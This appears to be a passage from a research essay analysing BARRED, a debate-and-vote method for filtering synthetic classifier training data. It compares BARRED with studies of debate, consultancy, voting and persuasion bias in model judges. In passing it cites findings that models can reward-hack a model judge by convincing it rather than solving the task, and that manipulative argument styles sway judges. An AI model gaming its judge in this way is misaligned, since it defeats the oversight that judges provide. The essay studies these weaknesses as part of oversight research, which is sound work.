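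In the first round, one judge accepted the label and the other rejected it. Each then read the other's response, and both revised their verdicts at the same time, so they swapped positions in the second round. The published objection is that all three questions can reasonably count as rephrasings of one message, because the user is "iterating on the same idea".

The generator responded by replacing the question about whether adding legs decreases the payout with a final question about whether the user can cash out before all the games finish. Only two questions about legs remain, which is below the limit whether or not opposites count as repeats. The label is now secure, but the example is too easy because a student model could classify it correctly by counting the related questions, without learning anything about opposites, which were the point of the instantiation.

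The judges had good reason to disagree, since the rule doesn't define a rephrasing. The instantiation settled whether opposites count, but the judges don't see instantiations. The rule applies when a user repeats a message "3 times", but this could mean three messages in total or an original followed by three repeats. Mazza and Levi describe the target label as covering up to three repetitions. By that description, the first draft deserved its label even if all three questions were the same.

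The company that wrote the rule could answer both questions in a sentence. BARRED has no step for asking the company, although Mazza and Levi mention human feedback as a future extension. Showing the judges the instantiation would also end the dispute, but the resulting classifier would enforce a definition that a language model invented and nobody approved.

#### The eye infection

The health advice task has a similar case. The target label was "not health advice", and the instantiation called for a reply that lists the typical symptoms of a condition or the body parts it affects. In the draft, someone asks about the types of infectious conjunctivitis and how doctors treat them. The chatbot describes the bacterial form (thick discharge), the viral form (watery discharge) and a form that affects newborns, but doesn't mention treatment.

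One judge accepted the label in both rounds, but the other rejected it both times because details such as the type of discharge could influence a reader's decisions about their health. The generator then removed every symptom. The new reply names the same forms of the disease and explains that they all affect the conjunctiva, the membrane that covers the white of the eye. It still satisfies the instantiation, but only because it mentions a body part. The example no longer tests whether a list of symptoms is advice, which was the difficult question.

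The judges had much the same dispute over vaccine adjuvants, where the dissenting judge gave way. The judges could reasonably treat the two replies differently, because a person with a sore eye might use a description of symptoms to decide whether to see a doctor, while few people would act on an explanation of adjuvants. But nothing in BARRED makes the judges apply such a distinction consistently, so what the student learns about the limits of "advice" depends partly on which judge happens to give way in each debate.

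#### The technicians' coordinates

In the GPS example, rewriting brought the text closer to the boundary. Both judges had rejected the draft in both rounds because it was labelled "compliant" but leaked coordinates. In the new version, the customer still asks for the technicians' coordinates, but the chatbot declines and offers the coordinates of two service centres instead.

This compliant conversation is a useful near miss because it contains a request for employees' locations and a reply with two sets of coordinates, so a student can't classify it correctly just by looking for numbers. Its one weakness is that the chatbot explicitly refuses to share the technicians' positions. A student might learn to treat any such refusal as a sign of compliance, even if the chatbot goes on to reveal a location.

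The kind of objection probably explains the different outcome. The GPS draft was far on the wrong side of the line, so correcting it meant moving it just across. The drafts about parlays and conjunctivitis were already close to the line, which is why the judges were split, and the easiest way to satisfy the remaining judge was to remove whatever made the case close. If this holds in general, rewriting improves drafts that miss their label by a wide margin and weakens those closest to what the generator was supposed to write.

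BARRED also throws away the leaked draft, which seems wasteful. Two judges called it a violation in both rounds while the advocate argued the opposite, which is stronger support than the vaccine example had when BARRED accepted it. If BARRED kept the draft as a violation, the draft and its rewrite would form a matched pair, similar to the pairs that *SingGuard-NSFA* generated on purpose. BARRED would have to draw its labels a little differently to keep the dataset balanced, but it has already generated the text.

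### The loss of disputed cases

The judges' personas probably leave a gap in the training data around the boundary. Suppose replies were rated from 0 for pure information to 10 for an instruction to take a particular drug. The lenient judge might count replies rated 4 or higher as health advice, and the strict judge only those rated 7 or higher. They would agree that a reply rated 2 is not advice and that one rated 9 is, but they would disagree about a reply rated 5, whatever the target label was.

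If neither judge changed its verdict, no reply rated between 4 and 7 would enter the training data under either label. A student could then set its threshold anywhere in that range and still classify every training example correctly. If the company's threshold was 5, the data would not help the student learn it. Debate narrows this gap whenever a judge changes its verdict, as in the vaccine example. Rewriting doesn't narrow it, because a rewrite that both judges accept is usually rated outside the disputed range.

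There is a good case for accepting this loss, because labels are most likely to be wrong where the judges disagree, and a wrong example can do more damage than a missing one. Having no check is worse, since without one Mazza and Levi's student model was 27 percentage points less accurate on human-labelled tests. But the gap is an inference from a few published examples, which Mazza and Levi chose to show how refinement helps. They did not measure how difficult their examples were before and after rewriting.

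The closest measurement comes from *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), which used a similar filter to build tests for models that grade customer service agents. The tests needed pairs of conversations in which one was known to be better. The researchers instructed an agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and used the instructions as the label. Two judge models then compared the conversations without seeing the instructions, and either could veto the pair. After a veto, the program generated both conversations again from the same instructions, up to two times. There was no advocate, and the agent received no objections.

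Chang and colleagues had three people compare the conversations in each of 150 pairs from the first attempts. The majority agreed with 73.3% of the labels before filtering and 84.6% afterwards. The filter also rejected close comparisons more often. Over all attempts, the judges passed 72.4% of the pairs with a good and a bad conversation, but only 52.5% of those with an acceptable and a bad one.

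This fits the idea that a filter removes borderline cases, but some of those cases should have been removed. Before filtering, people agreed with 80% of the labels on good and bad pairs and 66% on acceptable and bad pairs, so the close comparisons contained more errors. The surviving pairs also didn't seem much easier to judge. People's average confidence, on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after. Confidence is only a rough measure of difficulty, because people can feel certain and still disagree, but a filter that kept only obvious cases should have raised it more.

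The effect of the second judge is more of a concern for BARRED. The first judge rejected 36 of the 150 pairs, and people agreed with the labels on only 14 of these. The second judge rejected another ten, and people agreed with the labels on eight. Adding the second veto raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.6%. People were also less confident about those ten pairs, at 1.30 on average, so the second judge may have been removing examples that were correct but hard, though ten pairs are too few to be sure. Both of these judges had the same instructions, but BARRED gives its judges opposite leanings. That should produce more splits over correctly labeled examples, though BARRED's second round can recover some of them.

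Generating a rejected pair again from scratch often fails. The judges passed 68.4% of the pairs on the first attempt, 45.4% on the second and 35.8% on the third, as the remaining combinations became more difficult. BARRED's generator receives the judges' objections, so its later attempts should succeed more often. But a fresh attempt isn't written to satisfy an objection, so there is no particular reason for it to move away from the boundary between the labels. One compromise would be to give the generator the objections only when both judges reject a draft, as with the technicians' coordinates, and to start again when they split.

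The generated examples may already lack some difficult cases before the judges see them. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) trained a small model on generated and human examples and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label at each step of training. An example is easy if this probability stays high, and ambiguous if it swings up and down. Ambiguous examples tend to lie near the boundary between labels. In tests on sentiment and emotion classification, most of the generated datasets were easier than the human ones, and asking the generator for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect.

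The generators in those tests had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini may be better at writing boundary cases on request. If it isn't, the few it does write are more valuable, and losing them when the judges split does more harm. But Lago and colleagues found that students generally did worse when they trained only on the generated examples that were hardest to learn. A generated example can be hard to learn because it's a subtle case or because its label is wrong, and a filter that removes both kinds may still help the student.

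The same measurement could show whether BARRED's rewriting moves examples away from the boundary. Researchers could have a person label the drafts on which the judges split, then train a small model on these drafts and their rewrites together. If the probabilities varied less for the rewrites, the rewriting had made the examples easier. The labelled drafts would be useful either way, because BARRED now leaves them out, and the person labelling them would soon find out which parts of the rule need another sentence.

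## Whether arguing improves labels more than voting or a single critique

Mazza and Levi tested how much BARRED's debate helps by training student models on different versions of the data. One student trained on ordinary BARRED data, and another on the generator's first drafts, with no checking or rewriting. A third trained on drafts that a single model had written, criticised and then rewritten, a technique called self-refinement.

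| Check on the training data | Accuracy on human-made tests | Accuracy on synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and rewriting (BARRED) | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-refinement | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The tests contain similar numbers of each label, so guessing would score about 0.5. The student model learned little from first drafts, and self-refinement didn't help. Mazza and Levi say this is because a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement instead of finding its mistakes. They don't name the task or the student model behind these figures, and no student in their main results scored both 0.85 and 0.99. It is therefore unclear whether debate matters as much for their other rules.

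The score for unchecked drafts is surprisingly low. In the debates about plans, both judges immediately accepted just under 70% of the texts, which suggests that most drafts had the right label. If the other labels were wrong at random, a student would usually still learn the rule. Either the errors followed a pattern, or the generator was much worse at the tested task than at writing plans.

Mazza and Levi removed everything that BARRED adds to the first drafts in a single step: two judges, a rule that both must agree, rewriting in response to objections, and an advocate with a second round of discussion. They didn't test a version with the judges, the agreement rule and the rewriting but without the advocate or the discussion, so voting and rewriting might account for the whole gain.

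The acceptance rule makes this more likely. If the first verdicts are blind, as the printed prompts suggest, the discussion can only add to the examples that passed the first vote, so only that vote keeps wrong labels out. Arguing could still help by recovering correct examples that a judge misread, or by giving the generator better objections to work from.

### Who speaks and who decides

Other researchers have tested some of these parts separately, mostly on tasks with known answers. Their systems differ from BARRED in who argues, who decides and whether a question can go unanswered.

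| Arrangement | Who speaks | Who decides | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed advocate with judges (BARRED) | The advocate defends the target label, and the judges read each other's reasons | Two judges, who must agree | Only examples whose target label both judges accept |
| Two opposed debaters | One debater argues for each answer | A judge with no assigned side | An answer to every question |
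| Proposer with a free critic | The proposer defends its own answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees | A judge, usually a weaker model | A verdict on every answer |
| Independent votes | Nobody | The majority | An answer to every question |

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. A lone advocate is much like a consultant. The program assigns the advocate's side at random, so only the content of its argument can help the judge.

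Each of BARRED's judges also reads the other's reasons, a protection that the judge in a consultancy lacks. When the judges disagree, the one who rejected the label acts as a critic of the advocate.

How much debate improves on consultancy seems to depend on what the judge can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues found small effects or none when the judge could see all the information. When the passage is hidden, some of the benefit probably comes from debaters quoting it. BARRED resembles the second study, since its judges read the rule and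 the whole example.

### Two opposed arguments

In *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked one copy of LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, to explain why a meme was harmless and another to explain why it was harmful. Each copy had to argue its assigned side whether or not that side was correct, and neither replied to the other. A third copy chose the more reasonable explanation. The researchers then trained a small model to detect harmful memes, giving it each meme and both explanations, with the preferred one first.

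The labels for this training came with three public datasets. The debate supplied only explanations, so the system would be no use to a company without labelled examples. The debates would also have produced poor labels. When LLaVA chose between the two explanations without a trained model to correct it, it was right for 56% to 58% of memes, up from about 50% without the explanations. More than 40% of the labels in a dataset made this way would be wrong.

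Lin and colleagues also retrained the small model with one explanation or none. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Explanations in the input | Covid-19 memes | US politics memes | Facebook's hateful memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.0 | 90.7 | 75.6 |
| Only "harmless" | 85.3 | 88.8 | 72.6 |
| Only "harmful" | 82.2 | 89.1 | 70.6 |
| None | 83.3 | 88.2 | 73.6 |

The small student model did better with two opposed explanations than with none on every dataset, but it did worse with a single explanation than with none in three of six cases. The differences are only a few points, and the arguments here go to the student rather than to a panel that checks labels. But the student had thousands of correct labels from which to learn how much weight to give a one-sided argument. BARRED's judges have no such training, so a single advocate could easily mislead them more.

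### A critic that may agree or disagree

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a critic adds. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right and argues for that view. A weaker model, the judge, then gives the verdict. In the consultancy version, the judge reads only the proposer's solution and defence.

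The researchers used 976 programming problems and the 120 logic puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set, in which a model must infer how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. A program can check the answers to both. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had done its own checking instead of repeating what it had read.

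| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
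| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairings and made no significant difference to the other two, though the tests could have missed gains smaller than three to five points. The gain for the first pairing depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example before deciding, which led the judge to reject too many correct programs. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose from 69 to 77 while the debate score barely changed, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points across prompts and pairings.

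Two conditions distinguished the pairings that benefited from those that didn't. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the solution alone. The critics in the last two pairings had almost no such advantage. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings. Second, the judge had to test the critic's claims. The last two judges did less checking of their own after reading a critique.

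Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. One program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to s. It tested only whether s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied samples and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a case that breaks the program, the judge rederived the bound, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

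In the failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the warning. More rounds of argument would have helped little, because the judge was not reading the code.

#### What this implies for the advocate

On the three pairings where debate worked, it helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That rate was 7 to 10 points lower than under consultancy, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often. Consultancy had made judges more willing to agree with the proposer, right or wrong. In BARRED, accepting a wrong label usually does more harm than rejecting a good example. The advocate pushes the judges towards acceptance even when the label is wrong, whereas a free critic would push against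 acceptance.

One-sided argument also added little accuracy in the programming tests. Elasky and colleagues tried two Qwen judges and two prompts, and scores were 0.4 to 3.2 points higher when the judge saw the proposer's defense of its program than when it saw the program alone. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program, made no significant difference with the 35-billion-parameter judge and lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's score by 5.6 points.

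Another of their tests resembles BARRED because every role used the same model. They replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was already arguing, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain shrank because the stronger judge already scored 80.5 with consultancy, compared with 83.7 with debate, and not because the debates had become worse. Mazza and Levi use GPT-5-mini throughout BARRED, so a similar critic might improve its verdicts only slightly. An advocate that can't disagree seems unlikely to do better.

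Most of the benefit in the successful pairings came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed every later speech, including the proposer's defence, the scores didn't change significantly and the judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. BARRED could therefore replace its advocate with one critique from a model that is free to reject the label. The critique would be best placed after both judges have accepted an example, because BARRED never reconsiders accepted examples. The judges could still cast their first vote blind, and the critic would then look for wrong labels among the examples they accepted.

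A judge can check the answer to a code or logic puzzle, but can't always check a label that depends on a policy. The critic helped by reducing a verdict on a whole program to a small claim, such as the failure at n = 3. A critic can do the same with some policies. For the GPS rule, it could quote the line that gives a technician's position. But the dispute over the reply about vaccine adjuvants was about the meaning of "advice", so no line in the reply could settle it.

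### Votes without discussion

If most of BARRED's gain comes from having several judges, a simple vote should work nearly as well as debate. Evidence from other tasks mostly supports voting over discussion, although it also shows that extra votes can add very little.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether a student model had answered a question correctly. Each configuration made 64,824 judgements on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. *SLMJURY* then formed every possible three-member jury from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points for three times as many model runs, and most of the other juries did worse than Phi-4 alone. The best judges tended to make the same mistakes, which a majority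 vote can't correct.

Discussion lowered accuracy in all seven debates that Laddha and colleagues ran at their standard length. Three models gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. A team of three different models scored 3.29 points below its best member. The researchers suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to discuss, so a model that was right can adopt another's confident mistake.

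Their results also suggest that the lenient and strict personas BARRED uses to make its judges differ might add few independent opinions to a strong panel and many errors to a weak one. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across six personas, including a lenient and a strict one. Weaker judges did much worse with some personas. A strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model had room to reason, and a lenient one lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on quick verdicts by ten points. But these judges could see the reference answer, so their task was closer to marking with an answer key than to interpreting a policy.

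*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate when models had to answer questions themselves. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers either took the majority answer at once or first let the copies read one another's answers and revise. Across seven benchmarks, voting with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a single copy 72.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. A debate that beats a single model can therefore still do worse than a vote on the first answers.

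The Qwen average exaggerates the difference, however, because of one arithmetic benchmark, on which voting scored 99% and the debate with the best average scored 76%. Without that benchmark, the debate would be slightly ahead, at 73.4% to 73.2%. Some debates also beat voting on the task closest to safety labelling, which asks models to match the preferences in a dataset about helpful and harmless chatbot replies. With Llama, voting scored 49.7% on this task and the best debate 54.0%, but both are too inaccurate to be good sources of labels.

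#### Why discussion alone may not help

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent a model's belief as a weight for each possible answer, and the model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the others, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each model that gave it. Let α be the weight of the correct answer and S the sum of all the weights, so the chance of a correct answer is p = α/S. If the model reads n answers and each is correct with the same probability p, its expected chance afterwards is

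(α + np) / (S + n) = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

For example, a model with weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from similar models, on average three will be right and two wrong. Adding these to the weights gives 9 and 6, so the chance of a right answer is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower that chance, but the average stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the models' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round.

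The proof leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help, which is that true answers may have better arguments. In the proof's model, a careful refutation and an unsupported guess each add 1 to a weight. The proof shows that discussion can raise accuracy only if something favours true answers. Choi and colleagues added this artificially by preventing a model from abandoning a correct answer once it had given it. In five-round debates with Qwen, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 83%. Real systems can't do this because they don't know which answers are correct.

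BARRED's advocate adds a pull towards the target label. Suppose that a judge with the same weights of 6 and 4 reads one answer from a similar judge and one from the advocate. The judge's expected chance of a correct verdict rises from 60% to 63% if the target label is right, and falls to 55% if it is wrong. The advocate therefore improves the average verdict only if more than 60% of the target labels are right, so the generator has to be more reliable than the judge. That may well be true across all drafts, but wrong labels should be much more common among the drafts that reach discussion, because at least one judge has already rejected each of those labels.

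### The option to discard an example

BARRED can discard an example, which the voting and debate systems in these studies could not do. Elasky, Laddha, Choi and their colleagues scored their systems on every case, including the hardest. A filter for training data can discard doubtful examples and generate others, so its value depends on how many of the kept labels are correct and how useful the kept examples are. Discussion might therefore improve a dataset even if it doesn't improve accuracy across all cases.

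In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 800 have the right label. Each of two judges gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, which is an optimistic assumption for two copies of one model. On average, the first vote divides the drafts as follows.

| First vote | Drafts with a correct label | Drafts with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 648 | 2 |
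| The judges split | 144 | 36 |
| Both judges reject | 8 | 162 |

Keeping only the drafts that both judges accept gives 650 examples, of which two (0.3%) are mislabeled. Each judge is wrong far more often, but most of their mistakes lead to a discarded draft rather than a mislabeled example. A plain vote can therefore produce very clean data without arguing.

It also loses 144 correct drafts on which the judges split, and these are probably closer to the boundary than most. BARRED generates examples until it has 1,000, so without a discussion it would replace those drafts with ones that both judges accept at once, and the finished dataset would be the same size but easier. This is the strongest argument for the second round. If discussion kept three quarters of the correct split drafts and a quarter of the wrong ones, the dataset would gain 108 correct examples and nine more wrong labels,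 and its error rate would rise to 1.4%. That could be worthwhile for a student model that has to learn where the boundary is.

The exchange is worse if the discussion can't separate the two groups. If every split ended with both judges accepting the label, 38 of the dataset's 830 labels (4.6%) would be wrong, mostly near the boundary, where wrong labels do the most damage. The other studies' results still matter for a filter because they tested how well discussion separates right answers from wrong ones. They give little reason to expect good separation from models that only exchange verdicts, and somewhat more from a critic whose claims the judges can check.

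Mazza and Levi have published their code, so other researchers could test whether arguing improves the labels. They could train three student models on 1,000 examples each, the first using data from only the initial vote and rewriting, the second using data that also passed a single free critique, and the third using data from the full debate. If people also labeled the drafts on which the judges split, researchers could count how often the discussion saved a correct example and how often it let in a wrong one.

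## What the method assumes about its judges

BARRED keeps an example when its two judges agree on the target label, and no person checks the result. This works only if the judges can usually tell a right label from a wrong one, if good arguments persuade them more than bad ones, and if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Mazza and Levi published one result relevant to the judges' basic accuracy, but they did not test how arguments affect it or how often both judges make the same mistake. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from experiments in which models or people judged facts, puzzles or the quality of answers.

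### How accurate the judges are before any argument

Both judges are GPT-5-mini, which Mazza and Levi also tested as a prompted classifier for their four rules. On the human-made tests, it was right 94% of the time for repeated messages, 92% for plans, 87% for GPS coordinates and 73% for health advice. Its prompt included no persona or arguments, so these figures are a reasonable guide to the accuracy of a judge's first verdict.

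The health advice labels come from an existing benchmark. Its annotators may have defined "advice" differently from the judges, so some of the 27% could come from that difference and not from misreadings. A student trained on the judges' labels would learn the judges' definition either way.

GPT-5-mini scored much higher, at 94%, on a second set of health advice examples, which Mazza and Levi generated with a procedure similar to BARRED's and a person verified. That procedure probably meant GPT-5-mini judges had already rejected many of the texts they would have labelled differently. The 73% is therefore a better estimate of how a judge handles text that no similar model has filtered.

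### How arguments change a judge's accuracy

An argument helps only if it moves judges towards the truth more often than away from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research.

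Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the judge could question a single copy that defended the true statement in some runs and the false one in others. The experiments produced 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

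Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The gain in the debate group may slightly overstate debate's effect, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some people guessed both times, part of the improvement was their accuracy moving back towards 50%.

The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows six of them, where *p* is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. Researchers usually treat a *p* below .05 as significant.

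| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3 | 47.5 | below .01 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. These models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the true side could add little, while the false side could still mislead them. BARRED's judges also have little to learn from an argument because they read the whole example.

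Consultancy, the closer parallel to BARRED's advocate, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = .041). The comparison is somewhat unfair to BARRED because the consultant defended each statement equally often. Most of BARRED's target labels are probably correct, so its advocate should defend the correct answer more often than the consultant did.

In other runs, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 judges to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about the general topic. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of judges with the correct belief from 92% to 75%, and raised that of judges with the mistaken belief from 11% to 21%. The consultant could evidently change verdicts, but not mainly for the better. Debate instead moved judges slightly further towards whatever they had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded better to debate, which raised its accuracy from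 3.5% to 20.2% when it had been given a mistaken belief.

These judges had conflicting instructions, because they were also told to revise their belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues warn that a changed verdict may show which instruction the model followed rather than which argument it found better. BARRED has the same problem, since it tells one judge to allow no interpretive leeway and then asks that judge to consider other readings. The lenient judge in the vaccine debate may have changed sides only because it stopped following its persona.

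According to GDM Alignment's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. The paper found that an opposing debater can reduce this problem. BARRED's advocate has no opponent, but it also isn't trained to win arguments, so it is probably not very persuasive.

### Persuasion by style

Judges may also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four manipulative styles: anchoring (using early information to frame what follows), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length.

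Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The rewriting shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied the rewriting to both true and false accusations, so the shift measures persuasion, not accuracy. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

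The average manipulation may be weaker than this, because Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if it shifted at least one towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection makes the result for people harder to generalise, but it means every style could sway at least one model.

People were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% of the time when it came second. But each story always used the same speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. If the culprit was easier to spot in one pair of stories, that would produce a similar gap.

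Another finding is easier to apply to BARRED. People who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Better detectives may pay more attention to evidence, so telling everyone to do so might help less than the gap suggests. But BARRED could easily require each judge to quote the words in the example that decide the label.

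Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured similar weaknesses in models that had to choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from their smallest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. They also measured bias towards longer text by adding harmless filler to answers. This bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax. BARRED's judges don't choose between two texts, so they can't favour the first one in this way, but they could still give too much weight to a long or confident argument.

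Judges may also favor writing that is familiar to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged one another's answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. The effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. In BARRED, one model writes the examples, the advocate's arguments and the verdicts, so the arguments should be very familiar to the judges. The judges in the experiment were deciding which answer was better, though, and a preference for familiar prose wouldn't necessarily make a judge accept a wrong label.

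### Pressure to agree

In BARRED, a lone dissenting judge faces both the other judge and the advocate. Carro and colleagues studied this situation in panels of three or seven model judges. They gave each judge a correct or mistaken belief so that one view had a majority of one. After reading a debate, the judges shared their main points, replied to one another and gave final verdicts. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and their judges had different demographic personas.

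In the three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. BARRED doesn't tell its judges that they must agree, so the first pair of rates is the better comparison.

The next table separates minorities that were right from those that were wrong.

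| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way (%) | Wrong minority judges who switched to the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar judges | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven similar judges | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In similar panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong minorities were corrected. Diverse panels reversed this, significantly with seven judges but not with three (*p* = .21). Lack of confidence doesn't explain why correct judges in similar panels gave way, since they reported slightly more confidence than the wrong ones. When the researchers controlled for confidence, the difference between correct and wrong minorities in similar panels was not significant (*p* = .22), but being right still gave a minority no detectable advantage.

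Discussion also raised the accuracy of the seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of similar judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. This gap matters for BARRED, because it uses two personas but only one model.

In the earlier illustration of 1,000 drafts, the judges split on 144 drafts with correct labels and 36 with wrong ones. If the dissenting judge switched sides as often as in the similar three-judge panels, and the other judge never did, discussion would add about 25 correct examples and nine wrong ones. With the rates from diverse panels, it would add about 37 correct examples and seven wrong ones. The share of wrong labels among the added examples would fall from 27% to 15%. BARRED's real rates could be quite different, because one of the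 dissenter's two opponents is an advocate with a fixed position.

Older and smaller models showed a similar weakness. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models answered a question, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of the majority answer for all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On school mathematics, six of the ten teams improved.

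When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. A correct model was most likely to switch when no other model agreed with it, and BARRED's dissenting judge is always in that position. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that promised a reward for correct answers, but it didn't help, and in many cases the harmful switches increased. BARRED's warning against changing verdicts automatically is also only a prompt. GPT-5-mini is much more capable than these models and may follow the warning better, but nobody has compared BARRED's debates with and without it.

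In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzle debates, a model that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Models that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often: GPT-5-mini did so in 30.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34.4%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. A BARRED judge that accepts a wrong label is in a similar position to a model in a wrong majority, because the advocate always agrees with the label.

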